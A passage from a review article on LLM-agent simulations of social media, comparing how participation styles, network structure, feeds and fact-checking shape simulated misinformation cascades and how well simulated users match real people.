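| Proactive Contributor | Original posts | Posted in nearly every turn |
| Interactive Enthusiast | Many comments, likes and dislikes | Reacted in 86.7% |

The researchers wrote 140 identities, 35 each for people interested in healthcare, technology, religion and music, and combined each identity with every style to produce 980 agents. Each simulation ran for 25 steps. At each step, an agent saw recommended posts and chose to post, re-share, like, dislike, comment, follow someone or do nothing. The researchers ran the simulations with Llama 3 70B and again with Gemma 3 27B.

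An agent needs a record of its recent actions to keep to a style. La Gatta and colleagues added an activity memory with four counters, for posting, re-sharing, reacting and inactivity. Each counts the steps since the agent last did that. Suppose a Balanced Participant's counters stand at 0 for posting, 4 for re-sharing, 2 for reacting and 7 for inactivity. If it now re-shares a post, the re-sharing counter returns to 0 and the others rise to 1, 3 and 8. The program turns the counters into a short written report and includes it in the next prompt. An agent that has posted several times in a row can then use the report to decide to re-share something.

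Without the styles, the agents mostly talked past one another:

| Share of actions | Identity alone | Identity and participation style |
|---|---|---|
| Posting | 83.7% | 25.3% |
| Re-sharing | 0.004% | 19.2% |
| Liking, disliking or commenting | 16.3% | 25.5% |
| Doing nothing | 0.006% | 30.0% |

With 980 agents and 25 steps, 0.004% amounts to about one re-share in the whole simulation. When the researchers grouped agents by behaviour, 904 of the 980 identity-only agents were Proactive Contributors. These agents mainly wrote, although a nurse and a musician may have written about different things.

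Replacing the styles with high or low levels of each Big Five personality trait did not solve the problem. Some agents, such as those with low extraversion or high neuroticism, were inactive more often. But whatever their personality, the agents mostly posted or stayed inactive, and they hardly ever re-shared.

The first two conditions seem to differ in both the styles and the activity memory, because the identity-only agents reproduce an earlier version of the simulator that lacked this memory. The results therefore don't show how much each contributed, though the style prompts are so direct that they probably account for most of the difference.

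### How far the posts travelled

Chains of re-shares appeared when agents had participation styles. La Gatta and colleagues count the original post as the first link, so a post re-shared once forms a chain of length 2. The 3,619 chains had an average length of 2.53. Nearly two thirds had a length of 2, and the longest had a length of 10. These figures exclude posts that nobody re-shared, so the average post travelled less far than the figures might suggest.

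Proactive Contributors wrote about 40% of the posts that started re-sharing chains, and Balanced Participants wrote about 25%. From the first re-share onward, Content Amplifiers, Balanced Participants and Occasional Sharers did more than 90% of the re-sharing. By step 19, agents were reacting to or re-sharing already re-shared posts more often than originals, although new posts continued to appear.

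Average lengths varied little by topic, from 2.45 for technology to 2.66 for religion. Replacing the interest-based feed with random posts raised the overall average to 2.79. The experiments did not compare true and false posts, so they show how a simulator can produce cascades but not whether misinformation would travel further than accurate information.

To compare the agents with real users, the researchers took 1,001 people from Twitter data on the 2020 American election, all close to one highly connected account. They sorted them into seven groups by how often they posted, re-shared, reacted or did nothing, and matched each group to a style. They then created an agent for each user, with an identity inferred from the user's posts, and copied the real follower network.

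The simulated agents had similar patterns of activity to the users they represented, and the same styles were most prominent in the simulated and real networks. For example, Content Amplifiers re-shared others' posts the most, followed by Balanced Participants and Occasional Sharers. But the researchers had assigned the styles from the users' own activity, so an agent that followed its prompt would do well on the activity comparison. The prominence comparison is not much more demanding, because it ranks the styles by how much they re-share or react. La Gatta and colleagues did not compare the lengths of simulated and real cascades, which would have been a more independent test.

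The Twitter users also show that the first population, with 140 agents of each style, was artificial. Among the 1,001 real users, the researchers found 423 Occasional Sharers, 279 Silent Observers and 251 Content Amplifiers, but only 21 Balanced Participants and three Proactive Contributors. The average chain length of 2.53 therefore comes from a population in which a seventh of the members post almost constantly, and a more realistic mixture could give a different figure.

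### How much of the result is written in

An agent prompted to re-share will usually do so, so the rise from 0.004% to 19.2% partly reflects whether language models follow instructions. Because there are equal numbers of each style, the overall shares are largely an average of the behavior prescribed by seven sets of instructions. A researcher could raise re-sharing just by adding more Content Amplifiers.

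La Gatta and colleagues reply that the styles are tendencies, not rules. Occasional Engagers sometimes posted despite being instructed not to, and Interactive Enthusiasts did nothing about 10% of the time, though they were never instructed to rest. These departures show that the prompt does not fully determine what agents do, but they do not make the agents' behavior realistic. Occasional Engagers were instructed to give "minimal reactions", yet they reacted in three quarters of their turns. Words such as "occasionally" give a researcher poor control over how often agents act.

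The prompts shape the chains less directly, since none of them mentions how far a post should travel, but the chains may still result from the styles and the feed alone. The researchers could have tested this by running a version without a language model, in which each agent chose its actions at the same rates and picked posts from its feed at random. If the chains in that version also averaged about 2.5 in length, the language model's reading of the posts would have added little to the cascades.

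The result without styles is harder to dismiss, because nobody told those agents to avoid re-sharing. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with another model and platform. Its 558 agents ran on a small Qwen model and had the profiles and follower links of real users of the Chinese platform Weibo. They could read, like, repost, or quote a post with a comment. They mostly just read, and without further guidance reposts made up less than 0.2% of their actions.

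Peng and colleagues then told agents what other users typically did, without telling them to do the same. When the prompt described reposting as the usual way to pass posts on, reposts rose to between 1.6% and 5.5% of all actions. Reposting became the most common choice among agents that did more than read, but in most conditions agents became less likely to do more than read. Describing what is normal can therefore change which action agents choose without making them more active.

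Agents also engaged less when they had more to choose from. When posts had no earlier engagement and agents had no guidance about what was typical, the odds that an agent did more than read were 73% lower with 33 posts than with seven. Posts that had already collected likes and reposts attracted far more engagement. But Peng and colleagues did not assign this popularity at random, so some posts may have been popular simply because the agents liked their content.

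If a prompt says nothing about engagement, the language model falls back on its own tendencies, so a default prompt is not a neutral control. La Gatta and colleagues' identity-only agents usually wrote posts. Peng and colleagues' agents, which had no option to write a new post from scratch, usually read posts and sometimes liked one. Agents in both studies almost never re-shared posts.

If agents in a misinformation experiment hardly ever re-share posts, neither true nor false posts will spread far, and a fact-check or a new feed will appear to make no difference. Researchers should therefore check that cascades form before they compare conditions. They should also base the mixture of participation styles on real users, or at least show that their conclusions hold for several mixtures.

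### A menu or a yes-or-no question

In some simulations, personality strongly affects sharing, which seems to contradict La Gatta and colleagues. The results differ largely because the agents are asked different questions. In those simulations, as in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), an agent decides only whether to share a particular post. In La Gatta and colleagues' simulation, an agent chooses among re-sharing, writing a post, commenting and several other actions.

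A trait can have the same effect in both designs but be visible in only one. Suppose an agent chooses each available action with probability proportional to its weight. Doing nothing has a weight of 1, commenting 40 and writing a post 200. Re-sharing has a weight of 1 for an introverted agent and 2 for an extraverted one. These invented weights imitate the strong preference for posting in the identity-only runs.

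| | Introverted agent | Extraverted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of re-sharing when the only alternative is to do nothing | 50% | 67% |
| Chance of re-sharing from the full menu | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Extraversion doubles the weight of re-sharing in both rows. With a yes-or-no question, this raises the chance of re-sharing by 17 percentage points. With the full menu, the chance doubles, but both agents re-share so rarely that a short simulation could easily fail to show the difference.

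The format also determines whether a cascade can grow. If ten followers see each re-share once, a 50% chance of re-sharing leads to five further re-shares on average, and the post spreads rapidly. With a 0.4% chance, the average is only 0.04, and the post soon disappears. A simulator that asks yes-or-no questions may therefore exaggerate spread, while one that offers a full menu may eliminate it, even with the same personas and language model.

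Neither format reproduces how people scroll past most posts without considering whether to share them. A yes-or-no question can show which traits make an agent more willing to share a post once it is considering doing so. To set how often agents share, researchers need to know how many posts people see for each one they re-share. Peng and colleagues point out that platform data rarely record everything users saw and ignored.

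## How traits, networks and feeds together produce spread

A cascade tends to grow when each re-share leads to more than one further re-share on average, and to die out when it leads to fewer. Traits mostly affect how likely an agent is to re-share a post, while the network and the feed determine who sees it.

### The same news in three networks

*Large Language Model-driven Multi-Agent Simulation for News Diffusion Under Different Network Structures* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) varied both the agents' personalities and the shape of the network. The agents, run by GPT-3.5 Turbo, had an age, a gender and a high or low level of each Big Five trait. The prompt explained what the levels meant, for example that high extraversion means being sociable. The day after a story reached an agent, the researchers asked the agent for its opinion and for a yes-or-no answer, with reasons, on whether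 it would share the story with friends "based on your personality". If it said yes, the story went to all its neighbours in the network. Each run started with the best-connected agent and lasted seven simulated days. The researchers used five false political stories and excluded runs in which the first agent declined to share.

Li and colleagues tested each trait by setting it high or low for every agent in a random network and letting the other traits vary. High extraversion and high openness both increased sharing. They note that earlier studies of people found the same, and take this as a sign that the simulation is reliable. But the prompt described extraverts as sociable and open people as curious, then told the model to decide on the basis of personality, so the wording alone could produce this result. The effect of openness is also doubtful in people, since the open-minded people in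 Pratelli and Petrocchi's data judged headlines better than others did, although those data concerned accuracy ratings, not sharing.

The researchers also compared three kinds of network, this time with mixed personalities:

| Network | Structure | Average number of neighbours | Standard deviation | Pairs of neighbours who are linked | Speed of spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | A few agents have very many neighbours | 11.8 | 9.5 | 11% | Fastest |
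| Random | Links form by chance | 12.1 | 3.4 | 4% | Intermediate |
| High-brokerage | A few brokers connect tight clusters | 11.9 | 1.7 | 60% | Slowest |

Agents have about 12 neighbours on average in all three networks, so the average can't explain the difference in speed. A rough calculation can. Well-connected agents are at the end of more links, so an agent that receives a story through a link tends to have more neighbours than average. If m is the average number of neighbours and s is the standard deviation, the receiving agent has on average this many neighbours besides the sender:

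(m² + s²) / m − 1

This gives 18.5 neighbours in the scale-free network, 12.0 in the random one and 11.1 in the high-brokerage one. Some of them are also neighbours of the sender and have already received the story, so we reduce each number by the percentage of linked pairs, which leaves about 16.5, 11.5 and 4.4 new readers. For a story to keep spreading, the chance that a reader shares it must be above roughly 6%, 9% and 23% respectively.

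These thresholds determine how much a trait matters. Suppose a trait doubles the chance of sharing from 10% to 20%. In the scale-free network, each share leads to 3.3 further shares instead of 1.65, and the story spreads in both cases. In the high-brokerage network, each share leads to 0.88 further shares instead of 0.44, and the story dies out in both cases. But in the random network, doubling the chance from 5% to 10% raises the number of further shares from 0.58 to 1.15, which can make a story spread when it would otherwise die out. Li and colleagues tested personality only in the random network, so their results don't show whether extraversion matters more in some networks than in others.

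They also tried three countermeasures. In the first, they asked agents to add a comment when sharing, hoping that writing it would make them think. The other two began once a story had reached 10% of the agents. In one, they told agents that the story was false before the agents decided whether to share it. In the other, they blocked influencers, chosen for their many connections and high openness or extraversion.

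Asking for comments made no significant difference in any network. Some agents shared a story to ask their friends whether it was true. Blocking influencers reduced the proportion of agents who forwarded the story in all three networks. Announcing that the story was false reduced this proportion in the random and high-brokerage networks, but not significantly in the scale-free network, which the researchers consider the most like social media. In the scale-free network, the announcement reduced the number of agents who received the story, but by less than blocking did. The paper's conclusion describes both measures as particularly effective in scale-free networks, which conflicts with the result for forwarding.

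Because the program chose influencers by both personality and connections, the experiment can't show whether knowing their personality helped. Blocking the best-connected agents regardless of personality might have worked just as well. In a 2026 journal version, the team also simulated a community taken from real data and reported that the spread of news there qualitatively resembled that of real rumours.

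### True and false news in the same feed

*MOSAIC* mixes true and false stories in the same feeds, whereas Li and colleagues used only false ones. Its main simulations start with 50 agents and run for 40 steps, with up to two new agents joining at each step. Each agent has a persona, which includes details such as age, politics, hobbies and goals, and a memory, which stores past interactions and general conclusions the agent has drawn from them. Its feed contains up to 15 posts from accounts it follows and ten from others, generally with the newest first, and shows how many likes, comments and shares each post has. About one post in ten is a false story from a collection kept by NewsGuard, a company that tracks such stories. The true posts come from major news outlets.

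The researchers compared four conditions:

- **No fact-checking:** agents can like, share, comment on or ignore posts.
- **Community fact-checking:** agents can also attach notes to misleading posts and rate one another's notes, as users do on X.
- **Third-party fact-checking:** a separate language model reviews selected posts and removes those it judges false with at least 90% confidence.
- **Hybrid fact-checking:** both systems operate, and 70% confidence is enough to remove a post with community notes.

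The agents rarely shared false posts even without fact-checking:

| Model | False posts | Shares of true posts | Shares of false posts | False posts' part of all shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 of 500 | 84 | 2 | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42 of 420 | 55 | 2 | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42 of 420 | 14 | 0 | 0% |

False posts made up 10% of the posts in the GPT-4o simulation but received two of the 86 shares, when they would have received eight or nine if truth had made no difference. Agents shared each true post 0.19 times on average and each false one 0.04 times. This is the opposite of what Vosoughi and colleagues found on Twitter.

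The two results are hard to compare, however. The simulation produced fewer than one share for every five posts, so the researchers had hardly any cascades whose speed or depth they could measure. The true and false posts also differed in more than accuracy, because the researchers prioritized popular non-political articles for the true posts and drew the false ones from a database of widespread misinformation. Vosoughi and colleagues, by contrast, compared contested claims with one another. Agents that avoided controversy could produce the *MOSAIC* result even if they couldn't tell true from false.

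### What fact-checking changed

The researchers' counts give more support to their conclusion that fact-checking increases engagement with true news than to their conclusion that it suppresses misinformation. With GPT-4o agents and a third-party checker that reviewed five posts per step without web access, shares of true posts rose from 84 to 752, but shares of false posts also rose, from 2 to 31. The proportion of shares that went to false posts grew from 2.3% to 4.0%. False posts received more shares in every GPT-4o simulation with fact-checking than in the one without it, though the increases were small with community notes (from two to three) and in the hybrid condition (from two to seven).

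The removal of falsehoods also does not explain why engagement increased. In the Claude simulation, the third-party checker correctly identified no false posts, yet shares of true posts rose from 55 to 571. Agents may share more freely when they assume that somebody is checking the posts, much as people trust unlabelled headlines more when other headlines carry warnings. Chance may also have contributed. The paper reports one set of counts for each condition and no measure of how much the counts vary between runs. Agents can see which posts are already popular, so a small early difference may grow.

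The checkers' accuracy varied widely. Only about 22% of the posts that the GPT-4o checker judged false were false. With web access, it caught every false post, but the share of its "false" verdicts that were correct barely changed. When it could also review ten posts per step instead of five, that share rose to 51%, and it caught 90% of the false posts. The best results came from Claude in the hybrid condition, where every post judged false was false and the system caught 81% of the false posts.

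### The comparison with 204 people

To test how realistic its agents were, *MOSAIC* surveyed 204 Americans about their backgrounds, values and habits, then built one agent from each person's answers. The people and the agents reacted to the same 30 posts.

| Reaction | Average difference per post | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | People gave 2.17 more | 0.19 |
| Comments | Agents wrote 1.87 more | 0.30 |
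| Shares | People shared 0.80 more | 0.04 |

The researchers conclude that the agents "closely mirror" people, but a non-significant difference doesn't show that two groups are equivalent. A study with few or very variable observations can easily miss a real difference. The reported figures for likes imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1 fewer like per post for people than for agents to about 5 more. To show equivalence, the researchers would have had to set the largest acceptable difference beforehand, then show that the whole interval fell within that limit.

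The difference in sharing, the reaction that matters most for spread, was significant at the usual 0.05 level. The researchers call it "marginally significant" in one place and say in another that none of the three differences was significant.

They also compared people and agents within 52 demographic subgroups and found a significant difference in at least one reaction in 14 of them. With three tests per subgroup, chance alone would produce about seven such subgroups. The other 38 are only weak evidence that agents react as people do, because many contained few people.

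Even a perfect match on these averages would not show that each agent behaved like the person it was based on. It would also be weak evidence about reactions to misinformation, since only 10% of the posts were false and the researchers did not report reactions to them separately. Because everyone reacted to a fixed set of posts, the comparison can't show whether news would spread among the agents as it does among people.

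### Does safety training stop false news?

*MOSAIC* offers two explanations for the agents' reluctance to share false news but does not test either. Agents may pass over claims they are unsure about, and their training to be safe and helpful may discourage them from spreading doubtful or harmful material.

Safety training can't be the full explanation, because the GPT-3.5 agents in Li and colleagues' simulation also ran on a commercial model and still passed on false political stories. Those agents had to answer a direct question about one story, while *MOSAIC* agents chose among many posts and actions. Some of the GPT-3.5 agents also shared stories out of concern or to start a discussion, and safety training may not discourage sharing for reasons that seem responsible.

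Running *MOSAIC* with an uncensored model, such as the one *MPCG* uses, would be a more direct test. But an uncensored model may still recognise a well-known falsehood and ignore it, so the test would also need invented claims that no model could have seen in training. If the ordinary model avoided only familiar falsehoods, knowledge would be the likely cause. If it also avoided inflammatory invented claims that the uncensored model shared, safety training would be more likely.

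A case in *Ahead of the Spread* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) fits the safety explanation. The paper's system, AVOID, is designed to detect fake news before anyone has shared it. DeepSeek-V3 agents with personas based on real users' comments simulate how an article would spread, and a classifier then uses both the article and the simulated cascade to judge whether the article is fake. Most agents are ordinary users, but a few are "verifiers" that can check facts and issue warnings.

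One test article alleged a coup led by Barack Obama, secret meetings in tunnels and a plot to reduce the population. The article spread widely on social media, but in the simulation only a handful of agents took part in the cascade before it died out. Gu and colleagues suggest that the agents found the story too implausible and inflammatory to share, and that the model's safety training discouraged them further. This is a single example, and the verifiers may also have helped stop the spread. In another example, an agent with the persona of a strong Trump supporter immediately shared a false claim about a sudden 3 a.m. spike in votes, so a persona can sometimes overcome the model's caution.

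Averages can hide such failures. On one set of political news, AVOID's simulated cascades had an average depth of 4.45, close to the real average of 4.20. On a set of celebrity news, the simulated average was 3.22 and the real one was 3.09. But each simulation stopped at a fixed depth, which may have helped keep the averages realistic.

AVOID also classified 96.0% of the political articles correctly, compared with 92.6% for the best competing method. This accuracy doesn't show that its simulated cascades are realistic, because unrealistic behaviour can help the classifier. For example, agents may refuse to share a story that real users would share, because the model recognises it as false. The small cascade then helps the classifier identify the story as false.

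### Six changes to a platform

The networks in these simulations are largely fixed in advance, whereas on a real platform sharing also changes who follows whom. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) lets the network grow during the simulation. Its 500 GPT-4o-mini agents are based on respondents to an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one randomly chosen agent can post about a news headline, re-share a post or follow another user. The agent's feed shows five posts from accounts it follows and five popular posts from other accounts.

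The researchers measured three problems. The first was political segregation, which they expressed as

(links between political groups − links within them) / all links

This index averaged −0.84 over five runs, which means that about 92% of links stayed within a group. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone receives the same amount of attention and approaches 1 when one user receives all of it, was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for re-shares. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

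They then tested six changes, each in a more extreme form than a real platform would probably adopt:

| Change | Main result |
|---|---|
| Show posts from unfollowed accounts in order of time, not popularity | Attention became much more equal, but partisan users gained a larger advantage |
| Favour posts with few re-shares | Attention became somewhat more equal |
| Favour posts from political opponents | Little changed |
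| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | Segregation fell slightly and partisan users lost much of their advantage, but attention became less equal |
| Hide follower and re-share counts | Agents followed and re-shared somewhat more, with little effect on the three problems |
| Hide user biographies | Little changed |

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may come from the basic structure of social media, where emotional and partisan re-sharing determines who gains followers. They stress that the same problems appeared without a recommendation algorithm, but half of every feed in their basic platform consisted of posts chosen for popularity, which is a simple recommendation algorithm. When they ordered these posts by time instead, the Gini coefficient for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51, and the most popular account had 56 followers instead of 203, so the algorithm caused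 much of the inequality in this simulation. Their conclusion is more convincing for segregation, which remained strong under every change.

The strong segregation may reflect language models' stereotypes of partisans. Larooij and Törnberg found similar patterns with two other models, but those models could share the same stereotypes. The agents in their experiment were also unusually active, re-sharing in about half of their turns and writing posts in nearly all the rest. By contrast, when La Gatta and colleagues gave agents no participation styles, the agents almost never re-shared. Larooij and Törnberg's experiment did not distinguish true posts from false ones, so it shows how a feed can redistribute attention but not whether any of the six changes would reduce misinformation.

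### Persuasion passed on by other AI agents

An agent's belief may change because of the original persuader or a peer who repeats the message, and counting re-shares doesn't show which. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) separates these two sources of influence. It studies AI agents themselves and does not compare the results with people.

The researchers placed agents in five small networks taken from Twitter, with 18 to 42 accounts each. One agent argued for a policy statement, and in some runs a second agent argued against it. They tested four models from OpenAI and Google on 55 statements, across 4,400 runs of ten rounds each. Like IO Factory, the simulator recorded which agents saw which messages.

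After each round, every agent except the persuaders answered a question with seven options, from disagreement to agreement. The program calculated belief from the probability p that the model gave to each option k:

belief = the sum of p × (k − 1) / 6 over all seven options

An agent that divides its probability equally between the fifth and sixth options has a belief of 0.75. The researchers then estimated how belief changed with each additional exposure. When two persuaders competed, the four models gave these ranges:

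| Message | Change in belief per exposure |
|---|---|
| Directly from the supporter | +0.0025 to +0.0055 |
| Directly from the opponent | −0.0037 to −0.0069 |
| From the supporter, passed on by a peer | −0.0003 to +0.0005 |
| From the opponent, passed on by a peer | −0.0004 to −0.0053 |

Over a whole run, direct exposure was associated with a total shift of 0.16 to 0.26 towards the supporter's position and 0.22 to 0.32 towards the opponent's. The opponent's messages that peers passed on added only 0.015 to 0.053. Most of the measured influence therefore came directly from the original persuaders. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, because the opponent's messages had about as much effect per exposure when they came through peers as when they came directly.

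These estimates are associations, since the researchers did not randomly assign exposures. An agent's place in the network affected both what it saw and what it believed at the start. The estimates also work poorly when there is only one persuader. In the four sparser networks, between 69% and 83% of agents moved towards that persuader by at least 0.1, but the number of exposures hardly predicted how far an agent moved. Perhaps the first few messages caused most of the movement.

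The effect of the network also depended on whether the persuader had an opponent. In the densest network, only 22% to 52% of agents moved towards a lone persuader. But when an opponent was present, a larger percentage moved towards the supporter in the densest network than in the sparser ones. Average beliefs also ended closer to the opinion the model gave without any persona or feed, so the model's own leanings may have more influence when two persuaders argue for opposite sides.

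### What traits add to a fixed network and feed

A large experiment on feeds allows a direct comparison between the effects of an agent's traits and a post's position in the feed. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) gave 13,835 GPT-4o-mini agents an age, a gender and a level of education. At each of 20 steps, an agent saw 40 real Twitter posts and could like, comment on or re-share each one, or follow its author. The experiment was designed to increase engagement with verified news, so it did not test misinformation.

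| Feed | News engagements per agent per step |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.027 |
| Two news posts added | 0.227 |
| The same two posts, attributed to celebrities | 0.347 |
| Four news posts added | 0.363 |
| The same two posts, moved to first and third place | 1.618 |

Putting two posts at the top of the feed produced about seven times as much engagement as adding the same posts at random positions. Engagement differed by at most about 21% between education levels, and differences by age and sex were also small. The feed changes had similar effects in all the demographic groups.

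But the effect of position may be much smaller in people. Li, Wertz and colleagues point out that people scroll through a feed, while a language model receives all 40 posts in one prompt and may give certain parts more weight. In the unchanged feed, the first three posts received 70% of engagement. The researchers compared their results with a human experiment only for the added posts. Relative to the amount of news added, the effects were similar (1.33 and 1.11 in the simulation, 1.36 in people), although the human experiment measured news viewing on YouTube.

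Some traits matter even though demographics had little effect, since participation styles greatly changed re-sharing in La Gatta and colleagues' study. *MOSAIC* examined a wider range of traits in a separate simulation with 161 agents. It compared the 50 agents who received the most engagement with the 50 who received the least, and found no significant differences in eight attributes, including age, politics, hobbies and goals. The paper suggests that the feed may have created the inequality in engagement, because agents who gained followers early appeared in more feeds and so gained still more. With only 50 agents in each group, though, the comparison could have missed moderate differences.

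A trait's effect can also depend on the agent's position in the network. An agent that shares every false story has a much larger effect with 200 followers than with two. Researchers could measure this by keeping the network, the feed and the set of personas fixed while randomly reassigning the personas among the agents. The more the size of the cascades varied between assignments, the more the spread would depend on who held which position, and a large variation would mean that a few agents in important positions were driving it.

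Such shuffling would still ignore that, on real platforms, a person's place in a network may depend on personality, age or gender, as Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. An outgoing person may share more posts and also attract more followers, so the people most willing to share would have the largest audiences. In that case, a simulator that assigns personality and network position independently will underestimate how far their posts travel.

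## Whether simulated users respond as people do

The simulated cascades in AVOID had about the right average depth, yet its agents barely spread a false story that real users had shared widely. A simulator can resemble people in one respect and not in another, so researchers have to test the kind of resemblance that their conclusion depends on. These tests run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Test | What the researcher compares | What a pass supports |
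|---|---|---|
| Plausible text | Simulated posts with real ones | Using the posts as realistic examples |
| Averages | Overall levels of belief, sharing or activity | Estimating those levels in a similar population |
| Individuals | Each agent with the person it imitates | Predicting similar people's answers to similar questions |
| Relations | How strongly traits go with belief and sharing | Studying how those traits matter |
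| Collective patterns | Networks, cascades and divisions between groups | Proposing an explanation of a pattern, though others may fit as well |
| Interventions | A predicted change with the change in people | Choosing which similar measures to try on people |

The order is only rough, since a simulator may pass a demanding test by luck or because two errors cancel out. A pass also applies only to the population, subject and language model the researcher tested.

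### Posts that look real

*Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) points out that many studies evaluate simulations by using aggregate statistics or asking human raters whether the simulated behaviour is plausible. Neither method shows whether a model reproduces what particular people do. A language model can write a convincing post in the voice of an angry voter without predicting what a given voter would have written, or whether that voter would have posted.

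Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, compared a small Llama model's output with what real X users had written. Their data came from political discussions in the United States and Germany in early 2023. To imitate users' replies, they either put examples of a user's earlier replies in the prompt or fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on such data. The table shows how closely the results matched the real replies:

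| | English, prompt only | English, fine-tuned | German, prompt only | German, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap in wording (1 is identical) | 0.019 | 0.239 | 0.005 | 0.021 |
| Correlation in sentiment | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Distance in meaning (lower is better) | 2.01 | 1.43 | 3.86 | 2.89 |

The sentiment scores matter more than the low overlap in wording, which is not a serious failing because a person could make the same point in many ways. When the model was only prompted, as in most simulators, the tone of its English replies only weakly predicted the tone of the real ones. Fine-tuning helped a good deal in English and much less in German, although the German scores are less reliable because the measuring tools work better on English. Münker and colleagues recommend running a simulation only in the setting where its parts have passed such a test.

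They also trained a separate classifier to predict whether a user would reply to a post. In English, it was right about 97% of the time on a test set in which users had replied to exactly half the posts. On a real platform, people reply to far fewer. If a user saw 100 posts and replied to one, a classifier with the same error rates would predict the real reply almost every time, but it would also predict about 2.8 replies that the user never made. The simulated user would then reply nearly four times as often as the real one. The researchers also counted a post as ignored whenever the user had not commented on it, although the user may never have seen it.

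### Averages without the spread

Suppose five people rate a false claim from 1 (inaccurate) to 7 (accurate), and their ratings are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 7. Five agents rate the same claim 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3. Both averages are 2.2, but only the human group includes someone who is convinced, and that person may start a cascade.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that most studies comparing variation among simulated agents with variation among people found less among the agents. It also cites a review that describes agents as converging on an "average persona". In *Green Bots versus Red Bots*, Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues (2026) compared political personas generated by language models with data on real people. The personas had the broad orientation of their parties, but they varied too little within each party and repeated ideological stereotypes.

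Making every simulated supporter of a party typical of that party can change how a whole population behaves. In Weisbuch and colleagues' simulation, a few unusually open-minded agents brought two opposing clusters together, and a simulator with only typical supporters has no such agents. *MOSAIC*'s comparison with 204 people would not have revealed this problem, because it concerned average reactions.

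### Traits that predict too much

In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026), Choi, Young and Ferrara tested whether traits are related to belief and sharing in the same way in agents as in people. They used three online surveys, two from the United States and one from South Korea. Participants rated false claims about public health, climate change or pandemic politics, and said how willing they were to share each one. They also described their demographics, attitudes and habits, and the people they discussed things with.

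The researchers put each participant's answers into a profile and had a range of language models play that participant. The models rated the accuracy of claims, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, on a scale from 1 to 7. In a separate request, they rated their willingness to share each claim with friends or family. Because the requests were separate, a model could not copy its first answer into the second.

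The simulated answers roughly followed the distribution of the human ones and correlated moderately with them, so the agents did fairly well on averages and individuals. The relations between answers were much less realistic:

| | Public health | Climate change | Pandemic politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 486 | 377 | 708 |
| Correlation of belief with sharing, people | 0.606 | 0.418 | 0.342 |
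| Correlation of belief with sharing, simulation | 0.925 | 0.956 | 0.749 |
| Explained variance in belief, people | 0.069 | 0.102 | 0.228 |
| Explained variance in belief, simulation | 0.831 | 0.759 | 0.740 |
| Explained variance in sharing, people | 0.191 | 0.205 | 0.042 |
| Explained variance in sharing, simulation | 0.862 | 0.752 | 0.580 |

The simulated figures come from the original prompt. Reordering the parts of the profile, or replacing individual answers with summary scores, gave broadly similar results.

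In the simulation, an agent's belief nearly determined its willingness to share. People are less consistent, and Choi and colleagues cite a study in which people shared 16% of headlines despite judging them inaccurate. Reminders about accuracy work on people partly because of this gap between belief and sharing. If agents already share only what they believe, a reminder has almost nothing to correct, so a simulation could wrongly suggest that reminders are useless.

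Explained variance is the share of the differences between respondents' answers that a statistical model can predict from their profiles, ranging from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For belief in the health claims, it was 0.069 in people and 0.831 in the simulation.

Suppose a researcher uses the health profiles to pick out the half of the population predicted to be more gullible. If scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the people in that half would be more gullible than average, compared with 50% if they were chosen by coin toss. Among agents, the figure would be about 87%. A disinformation or fact-checking campaign aimed at the gullible half would therefore look far more efficient in the simulation than it would be in reality.

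People's beliefs also depend on experience, habit, mood and much else that no profile records. An agent has little besides its profile, so each trait has more influence on its behaviour than it would in a person. A simulator that turns traits into behaviour this neatly will exaggerate the importance of almost every trait it is built to study.

The agents also differ from people in how strongly traits affect their responses. When Choi and colleagues compared these effects, the largest differences involved attitudes and habits such as trust in science, political leaning and social media use, which tended to have more effect on the agents than on people.

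Averaging all the models' answers before calculating these correlations and explained variances probably inflated the simulated figures. It removes much of the random variation in each model's answers, whereas each person answered only once, so the human data still include variation from carelessness or mood. A single model's answers would probably be less predictable. But averaging is unlikely to account for the whole difference, since Pratelli and Petrocchi found inflated correlations in agents that ran on one model.

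### The missing influence of friends

Choi and colleagues also measured how much predictive power fell when they removed one kind of information. For example, if explained variance fell from 0.10 to 0.06 without information about personal networks, that information would account for 40% of the predictive power. In people, personal networks mattered as well as attitudes and habits, but in the simulation attitudes and habits dominated, and removing the networks made little or no difference.

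The models may have learned this emphasis from text about misinformation. The researchers examined 42,583 explanations that models gave for their answers, and these often mentioned political leaning and trust in science but seldom mentioned personal networks. Passages from one open training collection also linked misinformation with trust in science, social media use and health literacy. This evidence suggests, but doesn't show, that the training text caused the bias.

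A simulated platform can make up for part of the problem because ordinary code determines which posts reach an agent, though code cannot determine how people are affected when all their friends believe a rumour. The survey profiles only described those friends, whereas agents on a platform see what others post, and language models can follow visible peers too readily. The same agent might therefore ignore a social circle described in its persona and overreact to one in its feed.

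### Stated views and later conversations

Another test is whether an agent's behaviour fits what it has said about itself. Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, asked agents what they thought about nine subjects, from taxes to Coca-Cola versus Pepsi, and how open they were to changing their minds. Pairs of agents then discussed a subject, and another language model scored their final agreement from 1 to 5.

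The broad pattern was sensible. With Gemma 3 12B, agreement fell from an average of 3.76 when partners had the same view to 1.90 when their views were furthest apart. More open pairs also agreed more. But other results made little sense:

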